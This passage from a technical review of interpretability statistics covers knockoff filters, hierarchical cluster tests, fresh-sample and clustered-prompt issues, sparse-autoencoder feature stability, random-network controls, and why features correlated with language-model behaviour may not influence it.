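Enkhbayar applied the method to sentiment, using features from the fourth layer of Pythia-70M on 4,096 film review sentences labelled positive or negative. The second step fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to 512 features and 512 knockoffs. At $q = 0.1$ the threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. The formula allows this only if at most 11 features had a $W_j$ of $-0.158$ or less. The selected features had an average $W_j$ of 0.363, compared with 0.011 for the others.

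The 383 rejected features may well include relevant ones, especially where several features are near-copies and each adds little to the others. Enkhbayar nonetheless concludes that about 75% of the 512 features are noise or spurious correlations. According to the theory behind the method, irrelevant features get negative values half the time by chance, but Enkhbayar interprets the most negative values, down to $-0.445$, as signs of misleading features.

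The main doubt is whether these knockoffs meet the swapping requirement. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian distribution with the same means and nearly the same covariances as the features, after estimating 131,328 variances and covariances from the 4,096 sentences. One of the top ten features is zero on 95% of sentences, but its Gaussian knockoff is almost never exactly zero and is often negative, which a real activation cannot be. The feature and its knockoff are therefore not interchangeable, so the exact guarantee does not apply.

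The FDR may still be close to its target. Regression coefficients depend largely on averages and covariances, which the knockoffs roughly match, and a feature active on 5% of 4,096 sentences has about 200 non-zero values. The approximation is more doubtful for rarer features and for features with non-linear relationships. Suppose a behaviour occurs mainly when features A and B are both active, and feature D is active on nearly the same prompts. D may add nothing once A and B are known, but covariances capture only part of its relationship with them. D's Gaussian knockoff will be more weakly associated with the behaviour than D is, so D will tend to get a positive $W_j$ and may become a false positive. Enkhbayar reports no check of how well the Gaussian approximation fits.

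Near-copies also reduce power. For standardised features, Enkhbayar's version of the Gaussian method gives every feature the same correlation with its own knockoff, $1-s$, where $s$ can be at most twice the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. If any two features have a correlation of 0.95, $s$ is at most 0.1, so every feature correlates with its own knockoff at 0.9 or more. One pair of near-copies would therefore make all 512 features harder to distinguish from their knockoffs.

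Researchers could improve on this, because they can estimate the distribution of the features from millions of unlabelled prompts. They could model separately whether a feature activates and how strongly, so that the knockoffs have realistic zeros. They could then check the result with artificial scores, as with screening, by counting how often knockoffs select irrelevant features.

### Testing groups instead of single features

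When the data can't distinguish features that are near-copies of each other, a researcher can test them as a group and claim only that at least one member is relevant. Enkhbayar suggests hierarchical testing of groups as future work. Meinshausen published a method of this kind in 2008, which tests a tree of clusters from the top down.

1. Cluster the features by their correlations, without using the behaviour scores. The tree starts with one cluster of all $d$ features and divides into smaller ones, down to single features.
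2. For each cluster $G$, compute a p-value $p_G$ for the hypothesis that all its coefficients are zero, for example with an F-test that compares regressions with and without the cluster.
3. Starting at the top, reject the hypothesis for $G$ if $p_G \leq \alpha|G|/d$ and the hypothesis for the cluster directly above it was also rejected.
4. Report the smallest rejected clusters on each branch.

This controls the familywise error rate (FWER) over the entire tree. Consider the clusters that contain no relevant feature but lie directly below a cluster that does, or the top cluster if nothing is relevant. No feature belongs to two of them, so their sizes add up to at most $d$. A false positive anywhere in the tree requires the procedure to reject one of these clusters first, and by the union bound the probability of that is at most

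$$\sum_G \frac{\alpha|G|}{d} \leq \alpha.$$

The proof needs valid p-values, so the shortlist still has to contain every relevant feature that correlates with the ones tested.

In the earlier example, a relevant feature has a correlation of 0.3 with the score and a copy has a correlation of 0.99 with that feature. Both are on a shortlist of 50 that the researcher tests on 500 prompts. The threshold for the pair is $0.05\times2/50 = 0.002$, and its F-test has over 99% power. The test of all 50 features at the top of the tree passes less often, a little over 90% of the time. A separate test of the relevant feature would succeed in only 0.9% of studies. *Localizing predictive concepts* also uses nested clusters for its conditional tests.

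For some purposes, a researcher needs only the group. A monitor built on the copy would correlate with the behaviour at 0.297 instead of 0.3. Which feature the monitor uses could matter on new kinds of prompts, though, where the two features may no longer activate together.

Clustering by correlation groups features that activate together but separates the pieces of a split feature, because they rarely do. Comparing the directions that features add to the model's activations is a better way to find these pieces. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the two kinds of similarity are independent, so two features can have identical directions and never activate together, or perpendicular directions and always activate together. Researchers can add up the activations of features with similar directions and test the sum. For the ten equal pieces of a split concept, this restores the full correlation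 of 0.5. Absorbed features are harder to group this way. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between the direction of the "short" feature and the "starts with S" direction was only 0.12.

Grouping features can also prevent some of the errors caused by a missed feature. Suppose the researcher clusters the entire dictionary before screening and keeps or drops whole clusters. A and B correlate at 0.6, so they may fall in the same cluster, and keeping B would then keep A as well. The claim that something in their cluster is related to refusals would be true, even though B on its own would have been a false positive.

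## Learned dictionaries, reused prompts and what counts as a fresh sample

The proof that confirmation controls false positives assumes that the confirmation sample is independent of everything that led to the shortlist. Independence is usually easy to judge for an ordinary data set. It is harder to judge with a language model because somebody first had to train the dictionary that supplies the columns, researchers often build their prompts from a handful of templates, and many studies use the same public prompts.

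### A trained dictionary is a fixed function

Once training ends, a dictionary computes every feature by a fixed formula. Let $a(t)$ be the model's activations on prompt $t$, let $D_0$ be the text used to train the dictionary, and let $g_j$ be the encoder and pooling rule that turn activations into one number for feature $j$. Then

$$X_{ij} = g_j(a(t_i)),$$

and given $D_0$, nothing about $g_j$ is random. If the confirmation prompts are independent of each other, of $D_0$ and of the screening sample $D_1$, the earlier proof goes through with one more thing held fixed:

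$$P(V \geq 1 \mid D_0, D_1) \leq \alpha.$$

This holds even for a poor dictionary, which may contain no features worth finding but doesn't raise the error rate.

Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, make the same argument for social scientists who develop a coding scheme for documents. If they develop the scheme on the documents they later analyse, a change in one document's outcome can change the scheme and therefore the values recorded for all the others. The rows are then no longer independent, and the scheme may also fit noise in those documents. Egami and colleagues recommend developing the scheme on one set of documents and applying it unchanged to another.

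*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) follows this order to predict the outcomes of clinical trials from their protocols. Shen took a frozen dictionary of 65,536 features for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a language model named 11,082 of them without seeing any trial outcomes. A second model then tried to use each name alone to pick out the held-out passages on which the feature was active, and 1,772 names passed. Shen fitted a sparse regression for each of five tasks only after this check. Four of the regressions were each fitted on 6,000 past trials and the fifth on 1,129, and each was tested on about 1,000 other trials.

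The confirmation prompts are no longer a fresh sample if the dictionary was trained on them. How much this matters depends on whether the training used the behaviour scores. If it did, the features can fit chance patterns in the scores, and the p-values are invalid. If it used only the activations, a permutation test is still valid for the hypothesis that the scores are unrelated to the activations, because shuffling the scores leaves the dictionary unchanged. The test loses its exact guarantee for weaker hypotheses about single features. Moscovich (2019) found in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* that even steps that ignore the outcome, such as rescaling features or selecting them by variance, can bias estimates of prediction error in either direction.

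That result concerns prediction error, not p-values. The practical risk is small with a large dictionary, since 500 prompts of 20 tokens make up only 0.002% of a training set of 500 million tokens. The risk is real for a dictionary trained or fine-tuned on a few hundred prompts, because it could devote a feature to each one.

### Choices made after seeing the confirmation sample

A sample is more likely to stop being fresh because of the researcher's own decisions. Suppose a researcher confirms no features at one layer with average pooling, then tries three more layers and two more pooling rules on the same confirmation prompts, for a total of twelve combinations. If no feature is related to the behaviour and the twelve analyses are independent, each with a 5% familywise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive is $1-0.95^{12}$, or 46%. Real analyses of the same prompts overlap,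 so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

A researcher who carries all twelve combinations into confirmation, instead of choosing among them on the screening sample, has to correct for every test. With 50 features in each combination, there are 600 tests, and the cut-off rises from 3.29 to about 3.94. On 500 prompts, this raises the correlation needed for 80% power in the confirmation test from 0.183 to about 0.21.

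Researchers also have to settle the definition of the behaviour in advance. If a researcher reads the confirmation responses and then decides that a partial answer should count as a refusal, the score depends on the sample. The same problem arises when a language model proposes the definition from those responses. *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal, 2025) uses a language model to suggest how two groups of documents differ, and splits the sample to test the suggestions on documents the model has not seen.

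A researcher can use one confirmation sample to answer several questions if they list them all beforehand and correct for the total number, but they need a new sample to answer a question suggested by the results. This also applies to results from other research groups. If a researcher has read in a published study which prompts GPT-2 small fails on, those prompts are no longer a fresh sample for them, even if they have never run the model.

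### Prompts that come in groups

New prompts may still not be independent of each other. Ten prompts made from one template, or ten paraphrases of one question, carry less information than ten unrelated prompts. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance of an estimate. For an average score over groups of $m$ prompts, the design effect is $1+(m-1)\rho_Y$, where $\rho_Y$ is the correlation between the scores of two prompts in the same group.

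For an association between a feature and a score, the grouping of both matters. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) gives the corresponding factor for a regression coefficient, which for groups of equal size amounts to

$$\mathrm{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\,\rho_X\,\rho_Y,$$

where $\rho_X$ is the correlation between the feature's values on two prompts from the same group.

*When Does Heteroskedasticity Matter?* (2026) reports a simulation of both extremes, with 40 groups of ten observations and errors that correlated at 0.77 within each group. The true variance of the coefficient estimate was 7.94 times what the ordinary formula gives for a variable that was constant within each group ($\rho_X = 1$), and 0.23 times for one that varied only within groups ($\rho_X = -1/9$). Grouping therefore makes the usual test far too lenient for a feature that responds to the template, and too strict for one that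 responds to what changes inside it.

In language model evaluations, scores are often strongly correlated within groups of related questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared standard errors that allow for groups with ordinary ones on three tests taken by Anthropic's models. The standard errors that allow for groups were 1.10 and 3.05 times as large as the ordinary ones on two reading tests with several questions per passage, and 1.88 times as large on a mathematics test with 250 questions, each translated into ten languages. The last ratio implies that $\rho_Y$ is about 0.28.

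For a worked example, take 500 confirmation prompts made from 50 templates, ten from each, with $\rho_Y = 0.3$ and a feature that depends mostly on the template, so that $\rho_X = 0.8$. The design effect is

$$1 + 9\times0.8\times0.3 = 3.16,$$

and the 500 prompts are worth about 158 independent ones. At the cut-off of 3.29 for 50 features, an unrelated feature of this kind should pass 0.1% of the time. It actually passes about 6.4% of the time. If all 50 survivors were like this and none was related to the behaviour, the study would report about three false positives on average.

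Adding more prompts from the same templates helps very little. With 100 prompts per template instead of ten, the 5,000 prompts would be equivalent to about 202 independent ones. Spreading the original 500 prompts over 100 templates would make them equivalent to about 255.

Repeated answers to one prompt also form a group. If the researcher reads the features from the prompt, they are identical for every answer, so $\rho_X = 1$. In one of Miller's examples, where the probability of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, $\rho_Y$ is one third. A table of 100 prompts with ten answers each then has 1,000 rows but only as much information as 250 independent rows. Miller recommends averaging the answers into one score per prompt, and using the model's probability for the right answer where it is available, which removes the randomness of sampling answers.

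The remedy for templates is to treat the template as the unit at both stages. All the prompts from one template go into the same half of the split. Otherwise, a feature that happens to be active on a few difficult templates will look strong in both halves. The researcher can then test the survivors in one of several ways:

- average the feature and the score over each template, and treat the averages as the data;
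- shuffle whole templates' sets of scores instead of single scores, if all templates have the same number of prompts;
- use the multiplier bootstrap with one random weight per template instead of one per prompt.

If the variation of interest is within templates, for example when each template appears with and without a threat, shuffling the scores within templates is the better test. The same rules apply to prompts that share a source, such as questions about one passage or translations of one question.

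All of this is harder with few templates. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for standard errors that account for grouping, and reports that a nominal 5% test has an error rate of 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that such standard errors are unreliable in small evaluations because they rely on the same Gaussian approximation as ordinary standard errors.

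### The keys in GPT-2 small

The GPT-2 study by Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi helps show which of these problems a fresh sample would solve. Its task was indirect object identification, in which the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A program wrote each of the 300 prompts by drawing names from a list of 29 and choosing one of eight objects, one of eight locations and one of four sentence templates. The researchers read the features at layer 8 of the model's 12 layers.

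Of the 146 features that passed Holm's correction, the one labelled "cryptographic keys" had the largest effect, with a Cohen's d of 2.93. Its average activation was 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. The model failed on 93.3% of the prompts in which the object was "the keys" and on 7.5% of the others. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi write that they at first took this to mean that the model was confusing household keys with encryption keys, and that the confusion was disrupting the task.

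In one of three checks, they removed the feature's contribution from the model's activations at every token, which should have restored the right answers if the feature caused the failures. Accuracy on the 45 "keys" prompts fell from three right answers to two (6.7% to 4.4%), and accuracy on the other 255 prompts didn't change. The feature may be a by-product of reading the word, it may share its effect with the other features that respond to "keys", or the damage may happen at an earlier layer.

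The second check compared how well different inputs predict failure. It used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the prediction ranks a random failure above a random success. The AUC was 0.839 for the top feature alone, 0.927 for the top 100 features and 0.929 for the 768 raw activations from which the dictionary computes its features. The features did no better than the raw activations even though the researchers appear to have ranked them on all 300 prompts before cross-validating, which gives the features an advantage.

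The third check was to run the whole study with five random seeds, including the original, each giving 300 prompts from the same program. The failure rate on "the keys" ranged from 75.0% to 93.3%. The original run had the highest rate, and the other four averaged about 83%, so the first estimate was probably somewhat too high. The "cryptographic keys" feature ranked first only in the original run. Three other features ranked first in the other four runs, and all three had been in the original top five.

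The researchers also repeated the tests without the "keys" prompts, and only five features passed instead of 146. Part of the drop reflects lost statistical power, because only 19 failures remained. With so few, a feature needs a t-statistic of about 6.9 to pass the strictest threshold in Welch's test, instead of 5.3. But the largest effect also fell by half, to 1.40, so most of the original signal seems to have come from the word "keys".

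Whether the 300 prompts count as independent depends on the claim. The program drew each prompt separately, so they are independent for a claim about prompts from this program, and the association with "the keys" is beyond doubt. For a claim about objects in general, the sample size is eight. A feature that is active on only one of eight objects can't have a two-sided permutation p-value below $2/8$, however many prompts contain that object. With 100 objects, a feature active on only two would have a p-value of about 0.0004 if those two had the highest failure rates. A study of whether words with a second, technical meaning confuse the model would need a similar variety of objects.

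The table lists what might be wrong with the "cryptographic keys" result and whether a new sample from the same program would reveal it.

| Possible problem | Revealed by a fresh sample from the same program? | Otherwise revealed by |
|---|---|---|
| The feature passed by chance | Yes | |
| The effect is overestimated | Yes | |
| Another feature tracks the failures just as well | Partly, because the ranking changes | Tests of groups of features |
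| One word in the program accounts for the association | No | New objects, or a split by object |
| The label describes the wrong concept | No | Reading the prompts that activate the feature |
| The feature has no influence on the answer | No | Ablation |
| Other dictionaries lack the feature | No | A second dictionary |

A split by object would have stopped the feature from being confirmed. If "the keys" fell into the screening half, the feature would reach the shortlist but hardly ever activate on the confirmation prompts. If "the keys" fell into the confirmation half, the feature would hardly activate during screening, so it would not reach the shortlist.

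Confounding by particular words probably also occurs outside small artificial tasks. Ma and colleagues point out that written-out reasoning differs from direct answers in recurring words such as "Wait" and "But", so a feature that responds only to these words will track reasoning in any new sample from the same source.

### Whether features belong to the model or to the dictionary

A confirmed association is a fact about a fixed function of the model's activations. It doesn't show that the model itself contains a matching unit, or that another dictionary would. To find out, researchers train several dictionaries on the same model and compare the directions of their features. They usually count two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions, is at least 0.7.

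Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed that sets a dictionary's starting weights, and found that most features did not recur. Features missing from the other dictionary were often easy to interpret, so interpretability is not evidence that a feature is stable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the training 96 times on GPT-2 and got a more favourable result. Many features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few fell in between. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that stability nearly vanishes when the dictionary uses many features per token.

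*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared a dictionary trained on 500 million tokens with dictionaries trained on fewer. Using less training data barely affected how well the dictionaries reconstructed the model's activations, but it greatly reduced the share of matching features.

The most encouraging results come from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, published in October 2026. They propose that a model's representations are sums of a few "atomic" features out of a very large set, and prove that under certain conditions a dictionary of size $m$ recovers an atom when

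$$p_i \;\geq\; C\sum_{j>m}p_{(j)},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, $p_{(j)}$ is the same share for the $j$-th most common atom, and $C$ is a constant. A larger dictionary shrinks the sum on the right, so it should keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features.

| Study | Model | What differed between dictionaries | Features that recurred |
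|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 features | Seed | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 features | Seed | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 features | Seed | 75% on average |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 64 active per token | Seed | 64% in all three runs |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 256 active per token | Seed | 3% in all three runs |
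| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 5 million or 500 million training tokens | 2% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 50 million or 500 million training tokens | 29% |
| Peng and colleagues | Two embedding models, 4,096 features | Size, up to 131,072 | About 70% in all larger sizes |
| Peng and colleagues | The same two, 16,384 features | Training texts | 26% to 59% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, partly because Paulo and Belrose require a match in both the encoder and the decoder. They also found that larger dictionaries, more active features per token and shorter training all reduce the overlap. Peng and colleagues studied embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole text, so their figures may not carry over to a chat model's activations at each token. As a baseline, they compared principal components, the directions of greatest variance, across the same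 sets of training texts. At most 15% of the components matched, so similar texts alone don't explain the overlap between dictionaries.

Common features seem to recur more often than rare ones. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Rare features are therefore less likely to exist in another dictionary, as well as being harder to test. But frequency is a weak guide to whether any single feature is stable. Lim and colleagues predicted stability much better from crowding, a feature's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. A random stable feature had a higher crowding score than a random unstable one about 82% of the time, compared with 61% for frequency. They had expected crowded features to be less stable.

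Crowding can be computed from the dictionary's weights alone, so a researcher can use it to filter features before screening without using the behaviour scores. Filtering this way doesn't bring back the problem of near-copies, because the activations of a stable feature and its nearest neighbour in the dictionary were almost uncorrelated.

A direct check is to use a second dictionary, trained with another seed. Before confirmation, the researcher finds the closest match in it for each of the 50 survivors, and declares a feature positive only if both the feature and its match pass at 0.001. Requiring both to pass can't raise the familywise error rate, so the threshold doesn't need to be stricter. It also shouldn't reduce power much for stable features. In Lim and colleagues' data, the activations of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, so a feature that correlates with the score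 at 0.3 would typically have a match that correlates with it at about 0.27.

A feature with no match may still reflect something real in the model. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different dictionaries span much the same directions, but each dictionary divides them up differently. The model may therefore contain a stable pattern that no single feature represents, in which case it would be more appropriate to test the whole group.

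### Controls with random networks

Another way to test how much a feature depends on what the model learned is to run the same analysis on an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained dictionaries on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions with random weights. They had a language model describe each feature, then scored how well the descriptions predicted where the features activate. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random models. Features in random models mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens, while those in trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

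Dictionaries with partly random weights also score nearly as well as fully trained ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries with some weights frozen at, or held close to, their random starting values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for detecting known concepts with a few features, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. Training still has some value, since Shen reports that the share of the regression's features that could be named roughly halved with a random dictionary.

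*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish, recommends comparing every finding with what the same method produces on a randomised network. In its example, several directions in the activations of a language model with random weights correlated with sentiment at $p < 0.05$ across 300 film review sentences. Correcting for multiple tests should remove those correlations, but not associations that are stronger than chance and just as strong in a random network.

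In a study of behaviour, the scores must still come from the trained model, because a random network has no meaningful behaviour. The researcher would run the prompts through a randomised copy of the model, train a dictionary on its activations, and screen and confirm those features against the trained model's scores. If they track the behaviour as well as the trained model's features do, the association probably reflects the words in the prompt rather than anything the model has learned. The "cryptographic keys" feature would probably fail this comparison, because features of random networks also respond to single words. The trained model's failures would still be real, but the feature would provide no information about them beyond which prompts contain "keys".

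### The model's own neurons as candidates

Testing the model's own neurons avoids most of these doubts about dictionaries, because neurons have no separate training data, random seed or dictionary size to choose. The usual objection is that neurons respond to too many unrelated things to be worth finding.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues dispute this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which the interpretability company Goodfire published in November 2026. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9%, so the model relies mostly on the strong activations. Most neurons had a single role, or one that far outweighed the others. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and another model used these to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and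 colleagues argue that researchers can therefore study the model directly "rather than through a learned proxy".

Random text is an easy comparison, and other evidence is less favourable. In Shen's study, replacing dictionary features with either neurons or a random dictionary roughly halved the share that could be named. That study used a different model and a simpler way of writing descriptions, so the two results don't contradict each other outright.

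For the statistics, the shape of the data matters more than interpretability. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd. A plain correlation could miss a neuron that matters at both ends, because the two effects may cancel. One solution is to make two on/off columns from each neuron, one for each end, with cut-offs taken from unlabelled text, and treat them as rare features.

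Testing more candidates only slightly raises the correlation needed for 80% power. The study of fake citations mentioned earlier had 1,769,472 neurons, 72 times the size of the GPT-2 dictionary. With one column per neuron and 1,000 independent prompts, a single test of all of them has 80% power at a correlation of about 0.20, compared with 0.175 for the dictionary's 24,576 features. However, using neurons does not remove overlap, as the near-copies among the neurons of Gemma 3 4B showed.

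### The population a result describes

With either kind of candidate, a confirmed result applies to one model and one distribution of prompts, because the p-value is calculated for repeated draws of prompts from the same source, run through the same model. Miller describes this source as an unseen "super-population" of questions, from which the test questions are a sample. The researcher can describe that population exactly when a program generates the prompts, but less precisely when they are collected by hand. In that case, the error guarantee depends on how closely the prompts resemble random draws from the population.

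More prompts make the result more precise for that model, but they give no information about other models. Fine-tuning changes the activations, so the same dictionary may decompose them differently, and the researcher has to confirm the feature again. A claim about language models in general would need a sample of models, with each model as one unit. *GYROval* applies this reasoning to comparisons between models. Under its guideline of about 50 groups, very few studies of internal features could support such a general claim.

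## Whether features that track a behaviour also influence it

Corrections for multiple testing limit how often chance produces a positive result, but even the strictest test shows only that a feature and a behaviour are associated.

Suppose a feature responds to difficult questions, but nothing later in the model depends on it. Because the model fails more often on difficult questions, the feature will correlate with failure in every fresh sample, and its p-value will shrink as the sample grows, even though removing the feature would change no answers. Testing the conditional null doesn't solve this, because the feature still adds information beyond all the others if none of them measures difficulty equally well. The "cryptographic keys" feature in GPT-2 small may be an example, since removing it did not restore the right answers.

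To test whether a feature influences a behaviour, a researcher has to change the feature and observe the output. Ablation removes the feature's contribution to the activations, and steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to them.

### The effect of an intervention

Guo and colleagues argue that researchers who plan to intervene on features should estimate the effect of the intervention itself. Let $H$ be a prompt's activations at one layer, over all its tokens, and let $F(H)$ be an output that the model computes from them, such as the log-probability of the right answer. An intervention replaces $H$ with $H + \Delta(H)$. In steering, the edit $\Delta$ is the same for every prompt. In ablation, it is the feature's direction times minus its activation, so it varies between prompts and is zero wherever the feature is inactive. The average first-order effect is

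$$\alpha(\Delta) = E\!\left[\Delta(H)^{T}\,\nabla F(H)\right],$$

where the gradient $\nabla F$ measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation. One backward pass through the model, the computation that training also uses, gives the gradient for a prompt. Multiplying it by the edits then predicts the effect of every feature in the dictionary, so screening by estimated influence costs little more than screening by correlation.

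Guo and colleagues prove that activations and outputs alone do not in general determine $\alpha$. For example, suppose a model has two activations, and we observe two prompts with activations $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$ and outputs 0 and 1. The formulas $x_1$ and $x_1 + 5x_2$ both fit these outputs, but raising $x_2$ by 1 leaves the first unchanged and increases the second by 5. No correlation, t-test or regression on these data can distinguish the two formulas, because both produce the same data.

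In the general proof, $V$ is the subspace spanned by the differences between the observed activations, $x_1$ is now the activation vector of one observed prompt, and $\bar u$ is the average edit. For any vector $\zeta$ perpendicular to $V$, adding $\zeta^{T}(x - x_1)$ to $F(x)$ leaves every observed output unchanged but shifts $\alpha$ by $\bar u^{T}\zeta$. If $\bar u$ does not lie in $V$, the same data are therefore compatible with any value of $\alpha$, positive or negative.

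How much this matters depends on how varied the prompts are. Guo and colleagues analysed prompts in groups with the same task, answer and length. No group had more than eleven prompts, while the activations at a single token have between 768 and 4,096 entries. As expected with so few prompts, over 99.9% of a typical steering edit lay outside $V$. Many thousands of varied prompts could cover all directions, and then the proof would not apply. Even then, a feature's correlation with the output could be a poor guide to its influence, for three reasons that a second theorem separates.

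### Three sources of the gap

Suppose a researcher regresses the output on one feature and uses the slope to predict what an intervention will do. Call the prediction $\rho(\Delta)$, the slope times the average change in the feature. Guo and colleagues show that its difference from the first-order effect is exactly

$$\rho(\Delta) - \alpha(\Delta) = s + c - e.$$

The first term, $s$, is the Stein residual, which arises when the output is a curved function of the activations. The omitted-variable term, $c$, arises when other activations vary with the feature in the data but not in the intervention. The last term, $e$, is the covariance between the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity to it.

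Their example for the omitted-variable term has two activations that are exact copies, $H = (X, X)$, and an output that depends only on the second, $F(x) = x_2$. A regression of the output on the first copy has slope

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(X, X)}{\mathrm{var}(X)} = 1,$$

so it predicts that raising the first copy by 1 will raise the output by 1. The gradient is $(0,1)$ and the edit is $(1,0)$, so the actual effect is 0. In the data, both copies always rise together, by $(1,1)$. The difference between that pattern and the edit is $(0,1)$, and multiplying it by the gradient gives $c = 1$, the whole gap.

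The table adds the two other examples. The last column, the effect of the full edit, follows directly from the formulas.

| Term | Activations and output | Edit | Regression's prediction | First-order effect | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | $x$ is $-1$ or $1$, output $x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | Two copies, output $x_2$ | Add 1 to the first copy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
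| Edit–gradient covariance | $x$ is 0 or 2, output $x^2/4$ | Set $x$ to 0 | $-0.5$ | $-1$ | $-0.5$ |

In the bottom row, the regression correctly predicts the effect of the ablation, and the gradient overstates it by a factor of two. A gradient describes the effect of small changes, and removing a strongly active feature may not be a small change.

By the theorem, testing the conditional null with a regression on every activation in the layer would remove the omitted-variable term but leave the other two. A regression on only the 50 survivors leaves out most of the layer, so the omitted-variable term can remain too. Regression cannot separate the effects of exact copies of a feature, as Wasserman and Roeder's argument about near-duplicates implies, and more ordinary prompts would not help. An intervention can separate them because it can change one copy without changing the other.

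### Gradients and correlations on four models

Guo and colleagues measured the gap on four models with one dictionary each. Their eleven tasks included naming capital cities, completing antonyms, subtracting two-digit numbers and predicting the recipient's name, as in the GPT-2 study. Most comparisons used features that passed a Benjamini-Hochberg correction on an importance score that accounts for correlation among features. They measured all effects in standard deviations of the right answer's log-probability within a task, on prompts not used to select the features.

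| Model | First-order steering effect as a share of the regression slope (median) | Ablations whose sign the gradient predicted | Ablations whose sign the regression predicted | Extra effect of sets chosen by gradient over sets chosen by correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% | 0.40 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% | 0.37 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% | 2.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% | 0.19 |

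The regression slopes were typically 20 to 35 times too large. Sampling noise does not explain this, because in simulations where slope and effect differed only by noise, the median share was between 7% and 23%.

Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as a wrong sign, which helps explain why the rate of correct signs, 17%, was far worse than guessing. Their regression used only the feature's score at the last token, so it predicted no change whenever the feature was inactive there. When they averaged the score over the prompt's tokens instead, nearly all the zeros disappeared, but the predictions still had the opposite sign to the first-order effect for 16% to 54% of features, depending on the model and the kind of average. This suggests the regression was often uninformative about direction rather than reliably wrong.

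Gradients predicted the effects of small steering steps almost perfectly, with the right sign in all 380 cases tested. But those steps typically changed the probability of the answer by less than 0.1%. With a step as large as the feature's maximum activation, the sign was still right at least 93% of the time. With a step five times that size, the error was more than half the predicted effect for most features that had passed the importance test.

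For the last column of the table, Guo and colleagues chose sets of up to ten features using four fifths of the prompts, then ablated each set on the remaining fifth. Sets chosen by gradient had larger average effects than sets chosen by correlation, by a rank test or by regression slope in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had larger average effects than sets chosen by difference of class means in 24 of the 28, and than sets chosen by the importance score in 23, though the confidence interval for the average difference from the importance score included zero. The gradient rule had a built-in advantage, because it picks features for their predicted ablation effect and the experiment measured ablation effects. The experiment does show that these predictions carry over to new prompts.

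Guo and colleagues planned the comparison of slopes with first-order effects, the small steering steps and the single-feature ablations in advance. They designed the set comparison, the larger steps and the averaged regressions after seeing the overall results, though they fixed the set comparison before running it. They also chose their opening example after the fact. Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Removing the feature ranked first for importance changes this to 0.353, and removing the one ranked 23rd changes it to 0.403. The selection rule required gradients to have done better, so the example illustrates the difference but doesn't show how common it is.

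### Suppressing the features that mark wrong answers

If a feature marks wrong answers, suppressing it might correct them. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, tried this with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. They looked for features that were more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right ones, and excluded any that were also more active when the model was right but uncertain. Suppressing these features one at a time left accuracy nearly unchanged for 68% of the 137 tested in Llama, but for only 42% of the 195 tested in Gemma. The average change in Gemma was $-0.01$ percentage points, but gains and losses may have cancelled out.

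This is weaker evidence than it first appears that features can track a behaviour without influencing it, because some of the features may not track wrong answers at all. Patel and colleagues tested thousands of features at $p < 0.05$ without correcting for multiple comparisons. Classifiers trained on the features they found were barely better than chance at predicting correctness. When they moved the boundary between confident and uncertain answers to the median, only 7.5% of these features in Llama stayed in the same category, and most of the others were linked to uncertainty too.

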